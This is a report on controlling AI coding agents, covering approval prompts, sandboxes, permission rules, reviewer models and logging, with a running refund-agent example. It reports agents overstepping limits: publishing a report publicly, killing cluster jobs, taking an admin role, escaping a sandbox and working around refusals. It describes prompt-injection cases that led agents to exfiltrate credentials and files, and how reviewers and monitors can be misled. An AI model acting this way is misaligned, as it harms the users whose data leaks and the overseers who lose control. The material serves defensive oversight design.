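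Developers' preferences fall between approving everything and watching from a distance. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. They found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which calls for a checkpoint, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which calls for escalation. Users tended to want check-ins for the kinds of problems they had already had with agents. A pause when a run exceeded expectations was wanted by 63% of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, compared with 20% of the others. A pause when the agent departed from the plan was wanted by 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, compared with 34% of the others. The most common reason for stepping in,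 at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, which is the danger that approval prompts mainly address.

### Asking early enough

A misunderstanding is easiest to fix before the agent has built on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value as the agent works. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 task variants, then supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. Learning the goal at the 10% mark raised this to 78%, and learning it at the 30% mark raised it to 50%. By the 70% mark, learning it no longer helped. Information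 about which data to use lost value more slowly and still helped slightly up to the halfway point.

The steep decline for goals comes from just 18 pairings of a task and a model, on short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. On a set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark succeeded 71% of the time, against 46% for agents that never learned it. A third set showed no clear effect from when the agent learned the goal. The results support asking about goals early, but they don't show that a late question is always useless.

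When three models could choose when to ask the user questions, they asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave each model 100 office tasks and a tool for asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these results are better evidence of the problem than of how current products behave. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its tasks, compared with Claude's 11%, though other differences between the models could explain the gap.

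*SWE-Clar* (2026) compared two ways for an agent to clarify what a client wants from new software. In one, the agent asked all its questions before it began to code. In the other, it could keep asking as it worked. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and 7 succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. The paper suggests that new answers partway through may have kept unsettling the agents' earlier decisions.

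Some questions arise only after the agent has started work, however. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, consists of tasks with gaps and contradictions that the agent can find only as it explores. The score combines the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap with the share of gaps it asks about, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. In one common pattern of failure, the agent confidently held a false belief and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. An agent in that state won't ask for help, which is the best argument for keeping some checkpoints even when agents are good at asking.

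### Teaching agents when to ask

Several 2026 papers suggest that agents can learn better judgement about asking questions. Scale AI trained a mid-sized model with its benchmark's score as the reward. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to kinds of work it had not been trained on. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied a shopping assistant that has to work out which object a customer means. Before training, the assistant was right 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than a version that never asked anything (79.2%). Most of its questions offered further help, and very few were about which object the customer meant. After training, the better versions usually asked the right number of questions before answering.

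DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to calculate the asking rule. Before training, its decisions matched the rule 62% of the time. Telling it the relative costs or letting it reason at length made almost no difference alone, but doing both raised the match rate to 79%. After training, the rate was 100%, even on a kind of decision the model hadn't seen before. However, the prompt gave the model its probability of being right. Without that number, the model made one up, and the match rate fell to about 84%. The training taught the model to do the rule's arithmetic, but the hard part in practice is knowing the probability to use.

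Other methods estimate what an answer would change. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that simulates how much better it could act if it asked a question first. On a test of how well assistants meet people's preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it used about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to code. It runs programs to find out which open choices would change what the software does, and asks only about those the conversation hasn't settled. In the refund run, such a method might find that two definitions of a duplicate give different results for 12 customers, but only if it had thought of the second definition.

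*Hedwig* (2026) is a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's past decisions. It also has hard constraints, and it briefly explains each check-in. However, it could learn from bad decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps approving a kind of action may simply be tired of the prompts. An agent that treats those approvals as a preference would stop asking when the person was no longer reviewing its actions.

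### One check in the refund run

The natural place for a checkpoint in the refund run is after the second of its 283 calls, when the agent has written its list of matches but has not yet made a payment. By then it has only read one table and written another, so everything it has done can be reversed, and redoing the matches with a different rule would take moments.

The check has to show more than 140 names and amounts, or it will be no more useful than another approval prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an escalation name the outcome at stake, ask something the person can answer in one line, list the options and recommend one. A checkpoint could follow the same form: "I am ready to refund 140 customers. The rule treats any two equal charges on one day as a duplicate. Twelve of these customers have two active subscriptions. Should I refund them too, or hold them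 for review? I recommend holding them." The agent can report the twelve customers with two subscriptions only if someone designed the checkpoint to compare matches with customer accounts.

Without that comparison, the manager can open some accounts at random. Opening ten would give about a 60% chance of finding at least one gift subscription, and opening 20 would give about 86%. Checking 20 accounts at a minute each takes 20 minutes, while approving all 283 calls takes over an hour and a half. If the manager's time costs $30 an hour, the check costs $10. If each refund is $40, the 12 mistakes cost $480. By the asking rule, the check pays for itself if the chance that the list contains a fault of this size is more than about 2.4%, a threshold that allows for the sample missing the fault.

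The agent also has to wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if an agent keeps working while its question is pending, a refusal may arrive after the effects it should have prevented. A correct answer gives the agent the right list, but the agent could still pay someone twice or refund a customer who isn't on it, unless the payment tool blocks those payments.

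## The case for limits fixed in advance

A payment tool that blocks a second refund of the same charge protects the company even if nobody is watching the agent. The block works whether the agent misread its list, lost track of an earlier payment or followed instructions an attacker had planted. Supporters of fixed limits want as much protection as possible to work this way. The organisation decides beforehand what an agent can access and do, and software outside the model enforces the decision.

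### How enforcement works

Claude Code's sandbox uses features of the operating system, which already controls which files each program can open. A command in the sandbox, and any program it starts, can change files only in the project folder. To reach the internet, the command must go through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that an agent needs both limits, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one with free access to the file system could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

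Anthropic uses stricter isolation for people who can't judge a technical command. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). That code can access little beyond the folders the user has shared. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, fully editable, or editable without deletion.

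Credentials need limits too, because a password or access token works on systems outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on the web, its sandbox holds only a narrow credential for a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub, the code-hosting service. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions for a single session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

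Permission rules can govern business tools as well as files. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) describes a gateway, sold by Amazon's cloud-computing business, that sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a written rule allows it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

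AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John can use, for refunds of $500 or less. John's name comes from his login, which the model can't alter. The agent sets the amount in its tool call, but the tool pays exactly that amount, so checking it caps the payment. The rule is enforced exactly as written. The sample allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the stated policy permits.

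Rules of this kind apply to one call at a time and don't take earlier calls into account. A $500 cap on each refund would allow all 140 refunds of $40, or $5,600 in total. To cap the total, the payment tool or the harness has to track it and refuse further calls once the run reaches its limit. A rule also relies on the facts in the call being correct. Another example from AWS forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old but takes the order date from the tool call, so an agent that supplied a wrong date could get past it.

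### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published the settings it uses for Codex inside the company in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. They combine most of these methods:

| What the setting covers | OpenAI's setting |
|---|---|
| Files | Codex has to run in a sandbox, either read-only or with write access to a development folder |
| Web search | Results come from OpenAI's stored copies of pages |
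| Network | OpenAI's own sites and Microsoft's login page are open, the text-sharing site pastebin.com is blocked, and unfamiliar sites need approval |
| Credentials | Login details stay in the operating system's protected store, and staff can log in only through the company's ChatGPT workspace |
| Commands | Common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while rules can block dangerous ones or require approval |

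Employees can't switch off the sandbox, turn on live web search or unblock pastebin.com, because OpenAI puts these settings in a requirements file that only administrators control. Administrators can test different versions of the file with different teams.

The command rules distinguish commands that only read information from those that change something. An engineer's agent can list the company's running services and read their logs without asking, but that rule doesn't cover commands that restart or delete a service. A reviewer model handles requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work, and where they need adjusting. Its post describes the design of the limits but gives no figures for how much harm they have prevented.

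### Why limits might carry the main weight

People pay less attention as they answer more approval prompts, but a file restriction works the same way on every command. Such restrictions also make many prompts unnecessary. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but it means that a tighter boundary can give an agent more freedom to work.

Fixed limits also work without anyone knowing why an agent is acting. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action would have found that the user had. Anthropic concludes that only the environment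 could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the transfer.

An organisation can also examine a rule before any agent runs. AWS translates its rules into mathematical formulas and uses automated proofs to find rules that allow everything, can never apply or contradict each other. The same method shows what an edit would change. In one example, a shop forbids bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that the ban applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version would have refused, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter.

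### Willison's argument for removing access

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect the data and send it out. Willison thinks the only solution is to remove one of the three.

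The refund agent has all three, since it reads billing records, those records contain notes that customers typed, and it can send email. The company could restrict the email tool to sending one fixed message to the address on file, with no text from the agent. Customers would still get their apology, and text planted in a billing note couldn't make the agent leak other customers' details through that tool.

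Willison (2026) distrusts rules that list safe commands. In March 2026, he discussed an agent from the data company Snowflake that ran hostile code from planted text because the code was hidden inside a command on the agent's safe list. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to confine it with a sandbox outside the agent. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's command rules, which let commands that match a pattern run outside the sandbox. The risk is lower in OpenAI's published examples, which are narrow and cover only commands that read information.

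By August, Willison accepted that Claude Code's reviewer model was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he still wanted to run agents so that they "don't have access to data or tools that can cause harm". In a more recent project, he explored running an agent's code in a dedicated sandbox while the agent stays outside.

His argument is strongest against attackers, who need a route from planted text to something valuable. It helps less when the task requires the dangerous tool. The refund agent must be able to pay customers, so the company can only limit how much harm the payment tool can do.

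### Broad access and constant upkeep

Many useful tasks need wide access, and every new task may need new rules. Anthropic calls its own sandbox "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network weakens the isolation. The health company Garner Health adopted Claude Code's reviewer model for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says one benefit is not having to write lists of allowed commands by hand. The access organisations want to give is also growing. Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

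An agent can have broad access without the power to change things. Anthropic notes that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to live data. Administrators can also set limits once for a team, as OpenAI does, instead of once per task. To help draft the rules, AWS has a model translate them from plain-English requirements, then checks them with automated proofs. The proofs can show whether the rules contain a contradiction, but not whether a $500 cap is sensible.

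Even a sensible rule sets out only what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what is allowed from what the user intended. In the refund run, the manager intended to repay customers who had paid twice by mistake, but the permission covers any refund within the cap.

Configuration mistakes are a more serious problem, because people may watch an agent less closely when they trust a boundary that has a gap. Cowork's network limits had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files through this opening to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed, since the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats approving a site as permission to use every function reachable through it, and it changed the proxy to accept only requests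 that carry the session's own token. By that reasoning, OpenAI's rule opening all its own sites to Codex also permits every function reachable through those sites, unless another control narrows it.

A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not file-editing tools or connected tool servers, which run outside it. Isolation can also hide problems. Companies' security software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs Anthropic offers instead arrive after the fact. Capable models can escape some sandboxes. Willison recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from one during a security test and broke into another company's systems.

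Anthropic found that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. This is a reason to prefer established tools to custom ones, but someone still has to decide what goes on the approved list.

### When users write their own rules

Many programmers remove the limits on an agent when the choice is theirs. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, many users had given the agent very broad permission, and the share was rising by about one percentage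 point a week.

These people were probably trying to stop the prompts rather than define a safe boundary. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the figures, because it published them when it announced that a reviewer model would replace the prompts. Claude Code now ignores the broadest rules while the reviewer model is active, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

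*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested rules written by people outside the software industry. The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking an airport ride, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions, buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

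One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, allowing eight necessary ones and referring the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. People in the remaining group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

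| | Approval of each action (34 people) | Model review (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

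Protection was weak mainly because most of the rules left participants to decide at a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also blocked 11 necessary ones.

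Some participants could have blocked more actions without losing anything. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have been the right rule for that category, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants didn't know in advance what would come up, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. Yan can't explain why people with their own rules approved more overreach than the others did. Those who chose "ask" may have been more willing to approve such actions from the start, and the prompts they saw weren't a random selection.

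The measure may also overcount failures, because Yan classed an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant might welcome it. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. Some of them may have wanted the help.

Other reasons for caution are that the study was small, the day was scripted, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more people only for the group with its own rules. The 16 first recruits in that group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved each action, so the later recruits don't explain the result, but the estimate is imprecise. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask", since "spending money" covered both the ride they needed and the insurance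 they hadn't requested.

Because so few rules were decisive, the experiment is weak evidence against enforced limits. It more strongly suggests that ordinary users won't write firm limits when their only choices are this broad. Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to recipients the user has repeatedly approved. An employer can avoid the problem by having administrators set the firm limits, as OpenAI does.

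Plain-language rules also need a way to determine which tools they cover. Yan built a model-based classifier to do this and tested it separately from the experiment. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. A rule enforced this way loses much of the predictability that makes fixed limits attractive.

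### Caps in the refund run

A manager who expects about 30 refunds might cap the run at 40. The agent would then stop with 100 refunds still to make. If the 12 mistaken refunds were spread evenly through the list, three or four would already have gone out, at a loss of about $137 instead of $480. If the manager then simply raises the cap, the remaining mistaken refunds will go out too. Asking why there are so many duplicates may reveal the gift subscriptions. The harness could instead count the matches first and, if there are more than 40, stop the run before any money moves.

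Other limits would guard against different errors. The payment tool could block refunds larger than the original charge, or a second refund of the same charge. If the agent's database login allowed it to create tables but not delete them, the working table showing how it paired the charges would be preserved.

None of these limits separates the 12 mistaken refunds from the other 128. A rule against refunding customers with two active subscriptions would hold back all 12, but only someone who had already thought of gift subscriptions would write it.

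## The case for review by a second model

A fixed rule protects only against dangers its author thought of. A reviewer model can judge actions that nobody anticipated, because it checks each proposed action against the user's request. It replaces the person who would otherwise answer an approval prompt. Supporters want a model to settle routine cases so that people deal only with exceptions.

Two major coding agents gained such a reviewer in spring 2026. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. The systems differ in which actions they review and in what the reviewer can see.

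### One action in Claude Code

Anthropic gives an example from inside the company. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A call like this goes through up to five steps:

1. The harness checks the permission rules, which settle most of the calls they match.
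2. If no rule applies, the harness allows calls that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from sensitive files such as Claude Code's own settings. Programmers normally keep a history of their project's files, so they can review these edits later.
3. Other calls, including the attempt to publish the report, go to the reviewer model. In a first pass, the model answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
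4. If the first pass flags the call, the model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the second pass also finds the call dangerous, the harness refuses it and tells the agent why.

Reasoning about every call would be slow and expensive, and most calls clear the first pass, so the second pass reasons only about the calls that the first pass flags. It mainly clears harmless calls that were flagged by mistake. In Anthropic's March tests, it cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but let a few more dangerous actions through. The first pass has to be strict, because the second can't catch anything the first missed.

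Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to judge what a call would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the model should judge the program. If the agent chains several commands, the model should treat them as one action. A reviewer that follows these instructions has some chance of finding the hidden code that made Willison distrust lists of safe commands.

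The model works from a list, written in ordinary English, of actions to block, such as destroying data, sending secrets outside the company, disabling logs and changing live systems. By default, the model treats only the project folder and its linked online repositories as trusted. A company can add its own rules and describe which other servers and services it trusts.

### One action in Codex

OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. Suppose Codex needs to download a software package while fixing a bug, and asks to run the download command outside the sandbox. With Auto-review on, the harness sends this request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second agent receives the exact request and a condensed record of the session. It can look up missing facts but rarely does. It returns a verdict, a risk level from low to critical, a rating of how far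 the user authorised the action, and a written reason (Vaughan, 2026, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*).

Auto-review also handles requests to edit files outside the permitted folders, to use connected apps that need approval, and to open unfamiliar websites in a browser. It doesn't review anything the sandbox already allows. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the proportions with a snapshot from inside OpenAI, where 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adding narrow, specific permissions to the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

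The sandbox's boundary therefore matters more in Codex than in Claude Code's auto mode. A command that deletes files inside the project folder would normally go to Claude Code's reviewer, but Codex can run it without review.

### What the reviewer should see

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages, most tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tool results, which keeps the agent's arguments and any planted text away from it. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer never sees the file, but nothing in the user's request calls for sending the passwords, so the reviewer has enough reason to block the call.

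Anthropic also varied what the reviewer could read. The reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results also removes useful facts. If the agent looks up whether a code repository is public, the reviewer can see the command but not the answer. Software can fill some of these gaps without relying on the agent's account of events. Anthropic has done this with facts that the harness collects. Before a command that could discard recent changes, for instance, Claude Code checks for such changes and gives the reviewer the result. Companies can also write software that attaches notes for the reviewer to a tool's results.

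A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about suspicious text. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe's warning and then lead the agent to make a call that looks safe and authorised to a reviewer that never read the attack.

OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where the agent found a name or an address, but planted text and persuasive explanations can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but do not say whether this extra material was the cause.

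### When a request counts as permission

Both reviewers allow some dangerous actions if the user has asked for them, so they need a standard for consent. Anthropic's standard is strict, because an action can serve the user's goal without the user having agreed to it. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, which here is the particular branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as approval.

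A written exception can lift a soft block, as can the user's explicit request for that exact action. A hard block applies whatever the user says, and by default it covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Under a hard block, the employee's apparent consent in Anthropic's February exercise would no longer justify sending out the credentials, though the reviewer would still have to recognise what the command does.

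Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", auto mode's reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so the reviewer stops enforcing it if a summary of the history leaves that message out. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

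OpenAI's reviewer rates an action's risk separately from how clearly the user authorised it. For OpenAI's own staff, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions freely, but high-risk actions only when the user has authorised them clearly enough. An early version of the reviewer's code, *Add guardian approval MVP*, used a single risk score and approved an action only if the score was below 80. With separate ratings, the verdict also records whether the user requested a dangerous action or the agent chose it.

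Consent seems harder to judge than danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for approval.

### After a refusal

The agent can continue after a refusal. In auto mode, it receives the reason for the block, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. Codex's instruction says more explicitly that the agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. This addresses a complaint from Salerno and colleagues' interviews, made by the developer who refused several requests and then saw Codex carry on by another route, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction. In the OpenAI snapshot, Codex found a safer alternative after 4 of the 7 refusals and asked the user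 after the other 3.

Letting the agent continue also makes false alarms less disruptive. A needless refusal usually leads to one retry, while an approval prompt can hold up a run for as long as the user is away.

Both systems limit the number of refusals, in case an agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and the user gets approval prompts again. It resumes once the user approves the pending action. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn.

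These limits bring in a person only if one is available. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version keeps the refused action blocked but lets Claude continue the run. This avoids losing hours of work over a few false alarms, but nobody gets to consider why the agent kept proposing actions that the reviewer found dangerous.

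Users can ask for a refused action to go ahead. In Codex, this permits one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer receives the user's approval but can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, as Codex did with the early version of its reviewer.

### When agents delegate

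Because a sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as the user's, auto mode reviews delegated work at three points:

- Before the sub-agent starts, the reviewer reads the task and can refuse it. At this point it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.
- While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the same checks as the main agent's. A looser permission setting in the sub-agent's own configuration has no effect.
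- When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines its actions and its report. If either looks suspicious, the main agent still receives the report, but with a warning at the top.

The final check comes too late to stop any of the sub-agent's actions, and it helps only if the main agent acts on the warning. Auto mode also reviews messages between agents before delivering them.

### Why a model might carry the main weight

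A reviewer model can examine the two-hundredth call as closely as the first, which people find hard to do. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of permission prompts, a rate similar to that of Claude Code users. Most prompts probably concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

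The reviewer also has a narrower job than the agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, and engineers can test and improve that decision separately. However, the agent and the reviewer often come from the same company and may share blind spots.

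Two other incidents at Anthropic show what a reviewer can contribute. In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A reviewer model is particularly useful in the second case because an administrator might legitimately grant that role on another day. The role was dangerous here because it gave more access than the user had requested, which a fixed rule about roles would not have caught.

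If a model handles routine decisions, people can spend more time on the rest. In OpenAI's snapshot, 3 requests reached a person instead of 720, few enough that the person could open the relevant files before answering. Organisations can also reserve certain decisions for people. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule prompts the user even in auto mode, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists command rules in Codex that require fresh human approval. These rules can miss commands they are meant to catch. For example, a Claude Code rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match if the agent puts an option between the two words.

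Supporters also compare the reviewer with what some people do when prompts annoy them, which is to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts turned off, according to Anthropic's August figures. In one week, 13.4% of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version started that way. Trębacz and colleagues found a user whose settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks disabled. For these users, even a fallible reviewer is an improvement. But Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

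Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could submit innocent-looking requests or do harm inside the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary, because a reviewer can block a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasons, while a monitor can detect bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

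### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and Team subscribers in August 2026, and in late October began extending it to most other Claude apps on those plans. It has since made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Users and administrators can still choose a different setting. Sessions still start with approval prompts for Enterprise customers and people who pay through an API key if they use an older version, and for organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

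By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. The company has been more cautious with its customers. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide, recommends starting with user approval for most tasks. Desktop app users who want Auto-review have to enable it in the settings and then select it.

Amazon added a similar reviewer to Kiro on November 10. It approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it is unsure. Auto mode's reviewer, by contrast, passes decisions to the user only after repeated refusals.

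Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This suits a long task with clear instructions but is riskier when the instructions leave something out, because the reviewer checks for danger and consent but doesn't find out what the user meant.

### The refund run under review

In auto mode, the reviewer would see the manager's instruction to refund customers who had paid twice, followed by calls that each name a customer and an amount. It couldn't check the charges because it wouldn't see the billing rows. Each refund fits the instruction, so the 12 mistaken ones would probably pass with the other 128.

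A reviewer could read the manager's instruction more strictly, because the manager never named the customers. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. Auto mode blocks that action because the user may have meant another job. A reviewer using the same reasoning would block the first three refunds, and the manager would then get an approval prompt. That might reveal the matching rule, but only if the prompt shows it.

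The same standard of consent could lead the reviewer to block the wrong actions. The manager asked for refunds and didn't mention emails, so the reviewer has more reason to stop a harmless apology email than a mistaken payment. It also has little reason to stop the agent from deleting the working table, because the agent created that table during the run, and auto mode's default rules are much stricter about deleting things the agent didn't create.

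Codex's reviewer could see the billing rows if the payment tool's settings require approval for refunds, and it might notice if those rows show two separate subscriptions. But its job is to decide whether a refund is dangerous and whether it is authorised, so it has little reason to investigate a $40 refund that the manager asked for.

The manager could improve the odds by writing "I expect about 30 refunds; stop if there are more than 40." Auto mode's reviewer should treat this as a limit, but it would have to count the refunds correctly. A cap in the payment tool would be more reliable.

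The company could also give the reviewer better evidence. When the agent writes its list of matches, the company's software could look up each customer's account and attach a summary. Twelve summaries would each show two active subscriptions. The reviewer might then flag those refunds even if nobody at the company had thought of gift subscriptions, but someone would have had to decide to include account details.

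## The case for full records and review afterwards

Approval prompts, checkpoints, fixed limits and reviewer models all depend on someone deciding beforehand what to check. Nobody at the subscription company thought of gift subscriptions, so there was no check for them. With a complete record of the run, the company can still find out a week later what the agent did with them. Supporters of this approach let the agent work without interruption and have people review the runs that look wrong.

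### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues described three measures for making agents visible to the people affected by them. One is an agent identifier, a label on what an agent sends out that shows an agent is involved and perhaps which one. In a request to a payment processor, the identifier could be a line in the header. It can point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the organisation running it. If an agent were running financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier to find the card and ask that organisation to investigate or shut the agent down.

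Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems, without requiring anyone to store the activity. Because decisions have to be immediate, it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps. It can also combine information from several agents. For example, prices that move together might reveal collusion between agents that each look harmless alone.

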